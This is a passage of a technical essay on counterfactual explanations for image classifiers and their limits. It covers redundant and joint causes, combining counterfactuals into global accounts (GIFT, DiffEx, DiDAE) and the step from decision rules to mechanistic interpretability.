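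A counterfactual fails this test if the classifier could be any continuous function and the counterfactual is not guaranteed to be the closest one. A continuous function can pass through any finite list of points, and a random input will almost never coincide with the counterfactual, so every pattern of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations.

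Suppose a loan applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and that a higher income would never undo the approval. This settles the decision along a whole line of inputs, but random inputs almost never fall on that line. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that such a guarantee isn't enough to fix the decision rule without some form of stability, at the counterfactual or around the original input.

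Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual becomes informative if it is certain to be the closest one, or if the classifier is simple enough, for example if there is a known limit on how fast its score can change. Image methods seldom provide either guarantee.

The proofs are for tabular data and assume that inputs spread over the whole space, which realistic images do not. The argument about bending a function doesn't seem to depend on this, though. "Informative" is also a low standard, because settling the class in a tiny region around one image is enough to meet it, even if the rest of the rule is left undetermined.

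### When either feature is enough

Now suppose the classifier labels an image "wolf" if it contains snow or pointed ears. If a photograph has both, removing only one leaves the label unchanged. Editing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the classifier uses only these two.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock would have broken it on its own. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by the counterfactual test neither throw broke it. Mueller is writing about experiments on the parts inside a network, such as neurons, but the same logic applies to features of an image.

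Removing both features does flip the class, but the resulting counterfactual can also mislead. A viewer who sees only the photograph with both features and the one with neither can't tell whether either feature is enough, both are required, or only the snow or only the pointed ears matter. The two failed edits, which each removed one feature, would have shown that either is enough, but counterfactual methods normally discard edits that don't change the class.

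Recording the score as well as the class sometimes helps. Let $s$ be 1 if there is snow and 0 if not, let $e$ do the same for pointed ears, and let a positive score mean "wolf". With the score

$$f = 3s + 3e - 2$$

removing the snow lowers the score from 4 to 1 and the probability of "wolf" from 0.98 to 0.73, so the influence of the snow is visible. Mueller notes that causes inside networks generally add up like this, and that nobody had yet found truly simultaneous redundancy in large language models. But a network can also cap the combined evidence, as in

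$$f = 4\min(1,\; s+e) - 2$$

Here the score is 2 with one feature or with both, and removing either leaves no trace.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a feature where it is present and adding it where it is absent. For the wolf classifier, the two tests complement each other:

| Rule for "wolf" | Remove one feature from a photograph with both | Add one feature to a photograph with neither |
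|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | still "wolf" | becomes "wolf" |
| Both are required | becomes "not wolf" | still "not wolf" |

Mueller also recommends testing sets of causes together. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so in practice the search needs shortcuts, such as building up a set one feature at a time.

Redundancy does occur in real image classifiers. White and colleagues found it in some of their chest X-rays, and Chockler, Kelly and colleagues found it in ordinary photographs (*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, 2026). Their program, ReX, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the original label when a mask covers everything else. It divides the photograph into four random rectangles and classifies versions that show different combinations of them, because one rectangle alone may not be enough. It then subdivides the rectangles that matter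 and repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels, then reveals them in order until the label returns. For the classifier ResNet-50, about 3% of an ImageNet photograph was enough on average.

In one photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate regions that were each enough for the classifier to give the label "starfish". If each were enough regardless of its surroundings, a counterfactual would have to alter all four to change the label. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough by itself, while the front tyre seemed to need a small part of the rear one. But ReX tests each region only against a masked background, so the same region might not be enough in another scene.

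Redundancy can also distort a common test of heatmaps, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and treats a rapid fall in the classifier's confidence as a sign of a good heatmap. For the starfish, confidence fell slowly, averaging 0.32 of its original level over the whole deletion, compared with 0.1 for a bison that had only one important region. Chockler and colleagues argue that the slow fall results from the number of sufficient regions, not from a poor explanation.

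### When the rule requires both features

If a classifier labels an image "wolf" only when it shows both snow and pointed ears, removing either feature flips the class. A search for the smallest change returns whichever edit is smaller under its distance measure. If that edit removes the snow, the counterfactual leaves the ears untouched, although the classifier depends on them just as much. An engineer might then conclude that the classifier relies on snow alone and wrongly expect it to label a floppy-eared spaniel in snow "wolf".

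Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give a definition of explanation that handles both redundant and joint causes. It applies to a chosen set of possible images. Leaving aside some technicalities, a group of feature values in the original image explains its label if it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** giving any image in the set these values produces the same label.
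- **Necessity:** in every image that has these values and this label, at least one of the values belongs to a smallest group of features whose change would alter the label.
- **Minimality:** no smaller group of values meets the other two conditions.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with three voters in which a candidate needs only one vote. If A and C both vote for the candidate, changing A's vote alone would not alter the result, but changing both would, so A's vote belongs to a minimal group of votes that matters. A's vote is also enough to elect the candidate, so it counts as an explanation, and so does C's. An earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues accepts only the three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern consider unreasonable. They point out that a classifier could treat three pixels the same way. A photograph of a cat might likewise have several explanations,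 such as the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur.

Under this definition, a wolf photograph has two separate explanations if either feature is enough, and one explanation containing both if the rule requires both. But checking whether features are enough requires knowing how the classifier labels other photographs, which a counterfactual pair doesn't show.

Even a complete explanation of this kind would not determine the rule. Of the four rules in the first table, "snow" and "snow or no pointed ears" both give "snow" as the explanation for the original photograph, and the other two both give "snow and pointed ears". To choose within each pair, we would need the label of a photograph with neither feature, which no explanation of the original photograph includes. Still, a sufficient explanation determines far more labels than a counterfactual does. If it names two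 features out of ten, it determines the label for 256 of the 1,024 kinds of photograph.

### Reasons for one image and reasons for a class

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, some for single inputs and others for whole classes. A global necessary reason is something that every member of a class has, so any input without it belongs to another class. A local necessary reason is a part of one input for which any change, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the class.

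In the wolf example, snow is a local necessary reason for the original photograph under all four rules. It is a global necessary reason only under "snow" and "snow and pointed ears", because the other two rules also assign the label "wolf" to a photograph with neither feature. The counterfactual therefore shows that snow is a local necessary reason, but not whether it is a global one.

For a real photograph, a counterfactual may not even establish why the classifier gave that one image its label. Snow, for example, can be replaced by grass, sand or water. If the image generator replaces it with grass and the label changes, that shows only the effect of this replacement. Sand might have left the label unchanged.

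Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return the least demanding of the five types, a set of new values that changes the class of one input. Their example is a classifier that suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing the favourite activity to skiing changes the suggestion to the mountains. But on a mild day, the classifier suggests the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so the counterfactual doesn't show that liking skiing always rules out the cinema.

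Counterfactuals for single images are popular partly because they always exist and can be checked by running the classifier once on the changed input. Global reasons are much harder to check. For classifiers written as logical formulas, checking one is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method can need time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Some requirements for explanations also contradict each other. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can do all of the following for every classifier:

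- always return an explanation
- never return an empty one
- name only features of the input itself
- give every member of a class the same explanation

For example, the rule "both or neither" labels a photograph "wolf" if it has snow and pointed ears, or if it has no snow and floppy ears. These two kinds of photograph have no feature value in common, so no explanation that names only what a photograph contains could apply to both.

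### Whether one decision needs the whole rule

A defender of single counterfactuals could accept all this and reply that the aim was never to recover the rule. Someone who asks why this photograph was labelled "wolf" wants to know what would have changed the label, and "Without the snow, it would have been 'not wolf'" is a correct answer under all four rules.

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation seems to support this reply, because it treats explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It also requires explanations to be contrastive, which means they must explain why one thing happened rather than another. White and colleagues illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that the money was there. The priest had wanted to know why he robbed at all, but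 Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A counterfactual avoids this confusion because its two classes make the contrast explicit.

But Woodward's theory requires more than a contrast. In the passage that White and colleagues quote, an explanation must identify the factors behind an event and also "exhibit how it depends on those factors". They take this to require an equation that supports many counterfactuals, the same demand that White and d'Avila Garcez made. The wolf pair answers only one what-if question, and the four rules give different answers about what would have happened with snow and floppy ears.

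Other philosophical work treats counterfactuals alone as incomplete. Baron's *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023) discusses a review by Chou and colleagues, who argue that the counterfactual approach doesn't clearly provide causal understanding and trace the problem to the framework behind it. Baron also leads a University of Melbourne research project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to develop new kinds of explanation from interventionism, the family of theories that includes Woodward's.

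The reply therefore works only by answering a different question. One counterfactual can be enough for a loan applicant who needs a single route to approval, but not for an engineer who needs to know how the classifier will label the next photograph. And when an image has two features and either is enough for the label, no single feature made the difference even to this one decision.

### When a global summary misleads about one image

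Another defence of single-image counterfactuals is that global accounts can misdescribe individual images. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler point out that a property may matter to a classifier in general but not in a particular image, because something else may hide or outweigh it. Under the rule "snow and pointed ears", for example, removing snow flips the classification of every snowy photograph with pointed ears and none without. If half the snowy photographs show pointed ears, snow matters 50% of the time on average, which doesn't describe any single photograph.

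Penzel and Denzler's method gradually changes one property of a single image, usually with a text-guided image editor, and measures how steeply the classifier's output changes on average. They tried it on three cat-versus-dog classifiers. One was trained on dark cats and light dogs, one on light cats and dark dogs, and one on the original photographs. When they darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, the predictions of both biased classifiers changed, while the unbiased one still labelled it a dog. Darkening the background changed none of the three predictions.

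The average slopes showed the bias less clearly than the flips did, and alone would hardly have exposed it for this dog. They were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The difference was clearer when Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set. The average slopes were then 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

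They also used the slope to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. These predictions were right 84% and 82% of the time for the two biased classifiers, compared with 68% and 67% for the best heatmap method. The comparison favours the slope because it comes from the classifier's outputs during the same edit.

One experiment supports the case against relying on single images. Researchers trained networks to recognise young faces and tested them on one portrait after each of 100 passes through the training data. Two versions of DenseNet-121 classified the portrait correctly every time, but their sensitivity to greying hair rose and fell sharply. After some passes, making the hair grey flipped the class, and after others it didn't.

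Penzel and Denzler are right that a global summary can't replace examining individual images. But a complete decision rule wouldn't have this problem, because it would give the right label for every image and every edit. Their point also doesn't help anyone infer the rule from one image, which is what the objection is about.

### Testing more edits of the same image

Diverse counterfactuals are a more direct answer, because each additional edit can eliminate rules. Suppose someone also removes the pointed ears from the original wolf photograph. If the class changes, only the rules "snow and pointed ears" and "both or neither" remain. If it doesn't, only "snow" and "snow or no pointed ears" remain. Removing both features then identifies the rule, so three edits answer the objection completely when there are only two features.

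Using edits to eliminate possible decision rules works only if the researcher also records the edits that leave the class unchanged. Methods designed for diversity, such as DiVE and SCE, look for several edits that flip the class, but edits that don't flip it are just as useful for eliminating rules.

Working out the rule by testing every combination of features soon takes too many edits. If the labels of $m$ combinations of $n$ features are known, including the original photograph's, $2^{2^n-m}$ rules still fit. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can test quickly, but twenty have more than a million and thirty more than a billion. White and colleagues, for example, tested only about a fifth of the 4,096 combinations of 12 X-ray segments and relied on their equation for the rest. Using such an equation means assuming that the untested combinations follow the same pattern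 as the tested ones.

Testing every combination of edits would still miss any feature nobody thought to edit, such as a watermark that the original photograph doesn't contain. Photographs that do contain the watermark could reveal its effect, which is one reason to collect counterfactuals from many originals.

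## Combining many counterfactuals into a global account

Counterfactuals from a hundred photographs can cover more features than those from one, but each pair of original and counterfactual images still shows only how the classifier responds to a change in a single photograph. To describe the classifier in general, a researcher has to find what the pairs have in common and then check that this common feature is what changes the classifier's output.

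### Averaging what changed

The simplest way to combine counterfactuals is to measure the changes and average them. Goldwasser and Hooker do this with images that carry labels for attributes such as glasses or lipstick. For each attribute $a$ they train a small model $g_a$ that estimates the probability that a picture shows it. The attribute's score for one counterfactual is the change in that probability:

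$$\phi_a(x, x') = g_a(x') - g_a(x)$$

They then combine the scores from $n$ images, either ignoring the signs or keeping them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl|\phi_a(x_i, x_i')\bigr| \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,\phi_a(x_i, x_i')$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the counterfactual moved the classifier towards the positive class and −1 if it moved it away.

Suppose a smile classifier has labelled one portrait "not smiling" and another "smiling". The first counterfactual adds a smile and raises the probability of lipstick from 0.2 to 0.5. The second removes a smile and lowers the probability of lipstick from 0.6 to 0.3. The average absolute change is 0.3, and so is the signed average, which reverses the sign of the change when the smile is removed. If the second counterfactual had instead raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the average absolute change would still be 0.3 but the signed average would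 be zero. The signed average therefore filters out changes with no consistent direction, such as random changes in the background.

Averaging can't remove a change that the image generator makes every time. For the two imaginary hair classifiers, every counterfactual added 0.6 units of makeup for each unit of blond hair, so makeup would get 60% of hair's score for both, even though one ignores makeup. Using more portraits would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The method also scores only labelled attributes, so it would miss an unlabelled watermark.

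### Turning a pattern into a rule and testing it

These averages describe the edited pictures but don't show whether the classifier responds to each feature by itself. Testing that requires new edits. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) treat the pattern in a set of counterfactuals as a hypothesis and test it on other images.

They tried this first on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with up to ten simple objects in different colours, materials, shapes and sizes. They trained each classifier on a hidden rule, such as "output 1 if the scene contains a red metal object", and then tried to recover the rule in five stages:

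1. A counterfactual method alters about 100 scenes until the classifier's answer changes. For CLEVR this was OCTET, the method that moves and restyles objects.
2. A captioning model describes each change in words, for example that a red metal block became rubber.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions and proposes rules. It learns whether each change took the classifier from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, but not what the classes mean.
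4. An image editor adds the feature named in each rule to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it. The classifier then labels the edited pictures.
5. A person combines promising rules and puts the combinations through the same test.

The third stage needs several pairs because each one is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the output changes from 1 to 0, the classifier might be detecting red objects or only red metal ones, or brown objects might be evidence for class 0. On CLEVR, three pairs were usually enough for the language model to propose the right rule. On street scenes, where the descriptions were longer and less accurate, the model needed about 20.

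Editing is slow, so the fourth stage begins with a cheaper screen. Another model reports which of the unedited pictures show the feature, and a program discards rules whose feature has little statistical relationship with the classifier's output. The remaining rules get a score called the causal concept effect. Let $M(x)$ be the classifier's output, 0 or 1, let $x^{+c}$ be a picture after the editor has added concept $c$, and let $x^{-c}$ be one after the editor has removed it. The effect for a single picture is

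$$\text{ICE}_c(x) = \begin{cases} M(x^{+c}) - M(x) & \text{if } x \text{ lacks } c\\ M(x) - M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } x \text{ has } c\end{cases}$$

and the causal concept effect is the average over all the test pictures. It is 100% if adding the concept always turns a 0 into a 1 and removing it always does the reverse.

For the red metal classifier, "red object" is a partly correct rule. Removing every red object changes the output because it also removes the red metal one, but adding a red rubber ball has no effect. With a ResNet-34 classifier, the measured effect was 43% for "red object", 12% for "metal object" and 62% for "red metal object".

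Zablocki and colleagues tested six rules on two types of network. The hidden rule ranked first in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the ResNet-34 trained on red metal objects, where the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but not the two together. Combining them by hand gave the right rule. When the captioning model described each image separately instead of the change between images, the language model found the rule in only 4 of the 12 cases.

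The test was fairly easy in one respect, because Zablocki and colleagues left out rules that depended on changes of shape or size, which the captioning model couldn't describe.

The effects are also hard to interpret. The classifiers labelled between 96.3% and 99.3% of validation scenes correctly, so with perfect edits the true rules should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 24% and 72%. Most of the shortfall must come from the testing procedure, for instance from failed edits, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a concept accounts for 30% of the classifier's decisions. The order of the scores is more useful, but the gaps between them can be small. For one classifier, the true rule "metal object" scored 37.4% and the false rule "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two pictures in 200.

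### Different rules with the same average effects

Even with perfect edits, the causal concept effect can't always distinguish one rule from another. For the wolf classifier, suppose that photographs with only snow, only pointed ears, both, and neither are equally common.

| Rule for "wolf" | Effect of snow | Effect of pointed ears |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100% | 0% |
| Either is enough | 50% | 50% |
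| Both are required | 50% | 50% |
| Both or neither | 0% | 0% |

If either feature is enough for the label, snow affects the label only in photographs without pointed ears. If both are required, snow affects it only in photographs with pointed ears. Each group is half the collection, so the average effect of snow is 50% under both rules. If 90% of the photographs showed pointed ears, the average would be 10% under the first rule and 90% under the second. The average therefore depends on the collection of images as well as on the classifier.

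The last row is worse because every edit to the snow flips the class, but half the flips go towards "wolf" and half go away from it, so they cancel out. The screen would probably discard snow before any edits were made, since snowy photographs get the label "wolf" exactly as often as other photographs do.

In a revised version of the paper, Zablocki and colleagues added a second measure that exposes such cancellation: the share of pictures in which the edit changes the class in the expected direction. In the last row, this share would be 50% for snow, although the net effect is zero. It would still be 50% for both middle rules, so telling them apart requires edits that change the features together, or separate averages for photographs with and without pointed ears.

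### Old faces and traffic on the left

Zablocki and colleagues next studied a classifier that labels CelebA portraits "old" or "young". They tested proposed concepts on 200 portraits, half from each class. Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept, 10.5%, followed by wrinkles around the eyes at 9.0% and wrinkles on the forehead at 8.5%. Changing all three together had an effect of 26.8%.

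The revised version gives 11.5% for glasses and leaves the combination at 26.8%. It also shows that the glasses edits moved 16.0% of the portraits in the expected direction, which implies that 4.5% moved the other way, perhaps because some edits changed more than the glasses.

Zablocki and colleagues interpret the low figures for single concepts as a sign that the classifier doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. But the figures are also consistent with a classifier that adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. If a portrait is 2 points from the decision boundary, and editing the glasses and editing the wrinkles each move the score 1.2 points towards it, neither edit flips the class alone but the two together do. Similarly, glasses and a receding hairline had a combined effect of 24.6% in the first version, more than the 17% total of their separate effects (10.5% and 6.5%).

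Most of the classifier's behaviour remains unexplained. Changing all three features flipped the label in the expected direction for 28.9% of the portraits and in the other direction for about 2%, leaving it unchanged for roughly 69%. The classifier may use features that the language model never proposed, or the editor may have drawn wrinkles too faintly to matter. The 26.8% score doesn't measure how much of the rule is missing, because on CLEVR even a complete rule could score 24%.

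The procedure did put the driving classifier's planted fault into words. "Dense traffic in left lane" had an effect of 45% on the decision "cannot turn right". A language model asked to guess the classifier's biases from the class names alone never suggested this fault, and neither did one that received separate descriptions of the originals and the counterfactuals. The wording also meant that nobody had to spot the fault in the pictures, which about a third of the volunteers in the OCTET study had failed to do. But the description ranked second, behind "dense traffic" at 51%. Dense traffic usually includes cars on the left, so the ranking doesn't isolate the fault, and a person still has to recognise that cars on the left shouldn't prevent a right turn.

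### Testing a ready-made list of concepts

The guessing experiment bears on methods that skip the counterfactuals and start from a list. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, introduced one called DiffEx. A model that handles both images and text looks through sample pictures from a domain and writes a list of concepts in levels. For birds, "beak" leads to "beak shape", which leads to "hooked" or "curved". A text-guided image editor then applies each concept to a set of $N$ pictures, and the concept's importance is the resulting change in the average score for a class:

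$$I(c) = \left|\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i^{+c}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i)\;\right|$$

Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the highest-scoring broad concepts, adds more specific ones beneath them, and keeps an addition only if it raises the importance further.

Adding a collar to an image made one classifier more likely to label the animal "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs in the training photographs wore collars more often than cats did. An age classifier rated a face as older with a Balbo beard (a trimmed beard with a separate moustache) than with a full beard. Because DiffEx measures scores, it can detect influences too weak to change the predicted class. The causal concept effect misses these influences when it uses only the predicted classes.

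Opposing effects can cancel out in DiffEx too, because it averages them before taking the absolute value. Its search can also miss a specific concept if the broader one above it has little effect on average. The list of concepts is another limitation, since it contains what a model predicts will matter in pictures of dogs or faces. Collars are an obvious entry for pets, but traffic in the left lane is a less obvious one for a right turn. Counterfactuals revealed the effect of that traffic because they start from the classifier's own responses.

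In a user study with bird pictures, people picked the right attribute 88.4% of the time from DiffEx's output, compared with 76.5% for StylEx, an older GAN-based method, and 53% for heatmaps. This is good evidence that the edits are easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

### One direction for a whole dataset

Another way to get a global account is to look for a single edit that works on every image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) searches for one in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder. This model represents an image with a short list of numbers, typically 512, for most of the recognisable content and a noise pattern for details such as individual strands of hair.

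The method needs only one image and never uses the classifier's gradient. A program makes many small random changes to the 512 numbers that represent the image, generates a picture from each changed set, and records the classifier's score and how different the picture looks from the original. A small network learns to predict both measurements from the 512 numbers. The gradient of this network gives a direction that lowers the score while changing the picture as little as possible. To explain another image, the program shifts that image's numbers in the same direction by several distances.

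Sobieski and Biecek found that this direction could flip the classifier's decision across an entire dataset. It is surprising that one image is enough, but there is a simple condition under which it would be. If the score is nearly linear in the latent numbers,

$$f(z) \approx w^Tz + b$$

then the gradient is $w$ everywhere. Every image can use the same direction, and only the distance to the boundary differs. The successful transfer suggests that something close to this holds for their classifiers in this latent space. It is a real finding about the classifier as a whole, which no single counterfactual could provide.

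However, a shared direction shows little about which features matter. Take the imaginary hair classifier with the score $h + \tfrac{5}{3}m - 1$, and suppose that the latent space has separate coordinates for blond hair and makeup. In every portrait, the steepest direction adds five units of makeup for every three of blond hair. Someone could look at a thousand of these counterfactuals without learning whether hair or makeup alone would have been enough to change the classification. Hundreds of separate searches might have produced more varied counterfactuals.

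Sobieski and Biecek also compute directions from the small network's second derivatives. These are perpendicular to one another, work on fewer images and produce more varied edits. Bender and colleagues overlook them when they describe the method as having one direction per classifier, but their objection to mixed features still applies, because perpendicular directions can each mix features. For example, a direction that adds blond hair and makeup in equal amounts is perpendicular to one that adds blond hair and removes makeup in equal amounts, yet both change hair and makeup together.

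### Ranking features by confirmed flips

DiDAE, which Bender and colleagues published in full in October 2026, replaces the single direction with a dictionary of directions that each ideally stand for one recognisable feature. For photographs, they used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP, whose encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$. A sparse autoencoder had produced the dictionary by learning to rebuild each such list from a few directions at a time:

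$$z \approx \bar z + \sum_k c_k v_k$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average list, $v_k$ is the $k$-th direction, and $c_k$ is how strongly the picture shows it. A separately trained diffusion model turns an edited $z$ back into a picture.

The dictionary was not made for any particular classifier, so the first task is to find the few directions that matter to the one under study. DiDAE distils the classifier into a linear probe, a weighted sum that imitates the difference $y_i$ between the classifier's two scores for image $i$:

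$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl(\beta^Ta_i + b - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

The list $a_i$ records how closely the image matches each direction. The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so most directions end up with a weight of zero.

For each image and each remaining direction, a program moves $c_k$ to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, whichever brings the probe closer to changing its answer. If the probe gives the image a score of $P(z)$ and has weights $w$ in CLIP's space, reaching the boundary takes a step of

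$$\delta_k = -\frac{P(z)}{w^Tv_k}$$

With a score of 2 and $w^Tv_k = -0.5$, the step is 4. If $c_k$ starts at 1, the step raises it to 5. The program generates the picture if the highest recorded value is 6, but skips this direction for this image if the highest is 4.

The real classifier then labels the generated picture. A flip counts as confirmed only if the classifier's decision changes and CLIP's encoder shows that $c_k$ moved the intended way. DiDAE ranks the directions by their confirmed flips.

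This check matters because the probe is only an imitation. In one test, Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut by selecting training photographs so that jets of water helped distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The direction for water jets produced 444 flips in the probe, of which 92 passed the check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" produced the second-most flips in the probe, 309, but only 4 passed.

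DiDAE needs no search for each image, so it can make enough counterfactuals for such counts. On CelebA it produced about 14 per second, while the slower gradient-based methods took roughly 30 to 50 seconds to make one.

### The freight-car classifier

Bender and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, using features from the vision model DINOv3. Simply picking the dictionary direction most active in these photographs gave "trains", which does not explain how the classifier separates the two classes.

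DiDAE's ranking was more informative. The top direction was automatically named "bin", but its counterfactuals changed the body of the car, so it was a legitimate feature. Railway tracks came second, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The counterfactuals also showed that the direction named "tracks" actually represented a central view down a receding line rather than rails anywhere in the image.

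The researchers then retrained the classifier once on counterfactuals from the tracks direction, using CFKD, which adds misleading counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels. Accuracy, averaged over four groups (each class with and without tracks), rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the error by about a fifth.

This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the groups were small. Among photographs with tracks, the original classifier had made one mistake on 28 freight cars and one on 17 passenger cars. One more correct answer in the group of 28 would raise the average over four groups by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement of 0.8 points.

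The repair of the fireboat classifier is more convincing. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. On images without a water jet, where the shortcut would have caused mistakes, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, but it rose only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one.

Many of the tracks counterfactuals recomposed the whole scene, often leaving no car in it. With only two possible labels, the classifier labelled these empty tracks "freight car". The pictures show that a view down the rails pushes the classifier towards that label, but they are less informative about how much the rails matter when a passenger car is plainly visible. CLIP's encoder can confirm that an image changed along the tracks direction, but this doesn't rule out other changes.

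### What the ranking can miss

A shortcut can't appear in the ranking if the dictionary has no direction for it. The fireboat test doesn't measure this risk, because Bender and colleagues used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training photographs. The test shows only that the ranking can find a shortcut when the dictionary has a direction for it. A faint watermark that CLIP barely represents would be a harder case.

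Conversely, one feature can be spread over several directions. Bender and colleagues tried to repair a classifier of blond hair by deleting the direction for the shortcut from the vision model's representation. This removed 22.6% of the errors, compared with 70.6% for retraining on counterfactuals. They conclude that the model stores the same concept in several places. If so, the ranking may divide the confirmed flips for one shortcut among several entries, making each look less important than the shortcut is.

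The search only makes pictures for directions that the linear probe selects, so it can miss features that affect the classifier. Under the "both or neither" rule for wolves, with the four kinds of photograph equally common, the best linear imitation gives snow and pointed ears a weight of zero. Neither would become a candidate, so the search would never test whether changing them flips the real classifier's output. The check against the real classifier can't recover these features, because it only removes directions that the probe wrongly included.

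Even when the ranking includes the right features, it only lists features that can each change the decision and doesn't show how they interact. In the same collection of wolf photographs, counts of confirmed flips, like the causal concept effect, can't distinguish a classifier that needs either feature from one that needs both. DiDAE can edit two directions at once, lowering one and raising the other, but it does this to get far enough to cross the boundary and then treats the pair as a single direction.

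Finally, someone has to decide which features are shortcuts. DiDAE requires one judgement per direction instead of one per counterfactual. With 4 directions, 10 classifiers and 200 counterfactuals for each combination, a person makes 4 decisions instead of 8,000. On the artificial squares, this did not reduce accuracy. On blond hair, the share of errors removed fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and one label covered both good and bad counterfactuals.

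For the ImageNet classifiers, the paper's first author made these judgements, knowing what the method was supposed to find. Some were easy, such as the water jet, but others required interpretation, as when "bin" turned out to mean the body of a freight car. A judge could also have read the pictures of tracks as showing a typical setting for freight trains, or as failing to show a car. Bender and colleagues propose a blinded study of unfiltered counterfactuals as future work.

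## Why the decision rule is still not the internal computation

Even if someone tested every possible edit of every photograph and wrote down the classifier's complete decision rule, they still wouldn't know how the classifier computes it. The two imaginary smile networks, for example, follow the same rule but compute it differently.

### Two circuits for one rule

Take a classifier that answers 1 when a photograph contains exactly one of two features, $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. Two small networks could do this, each with two hidden units, which are numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The "overlap" network checks for either feature, then rules out photographs with both:

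$$h_1 = a \text{ or } b, \qquad h_2 = a \text{ and } b, \qquad \text{answer} = h_1 \text{ and not } h_2$$

The "one-sided" network looks for each feature without the other:

$$h_1 = a \text{ without } b, \qquad h_2 = b \text{ without } a, \qquad \text{answer} = h_1 \text{ or } h_2$$

| $a, b$ | Answer of both networks | Overlap: $h_1, h_2$ | One-sided: $h_1, h_2$ | Overlap, with $h_2$ set to 0 | One-sided, with $h_2$ set to 0 |
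|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Editing a photograph moves it from one row to another, and the two networks give the same answer in every row, so they have the same counterfactuals. Saliency maps wouldn't distinguish the networks either if their scores agreed on every possible image, because the derivatives of those scores would agree too.

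The networks give different answers only when someone changes a hidden unit. Setting $h_2$ to 0 makes the overlap network answer 1 for a photograph with both features, while its other answers stay the same. In the one-sided network, the same change switches the answer to 0 for a photograph with only $b$.

### Intervening inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network computes its outputs by changing hidden units and recording the effects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this approach with behavioural evaluation, which examines what outputs a model produces, and input attribution, which identifies which inputs matter. Browne and Swift had already concluded from the problems with pixel counterfactuals that explaining deep networks would require interpreting their hidden layers.

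*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation its researchers seek. Such an explanation must be "model-level" (about the network itself rather than the software around it), "ontic" (referring to things that really exist in the network), "causal-mechanistic" (tracing a continuous chain of causes from input to output) and "falsifiable" (making claims that an experiment could refute).

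They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The overlap circuit is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the one-sided network.

Testing explanatory faithfulness requires comparing the network's steps with those of an algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to do this. A researcher proposes an algorithm and states which hidden units correspond to which of its steps. The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, a program sets the chosen units to the values they take for the source. It makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention,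 and the share of interventions with matching outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

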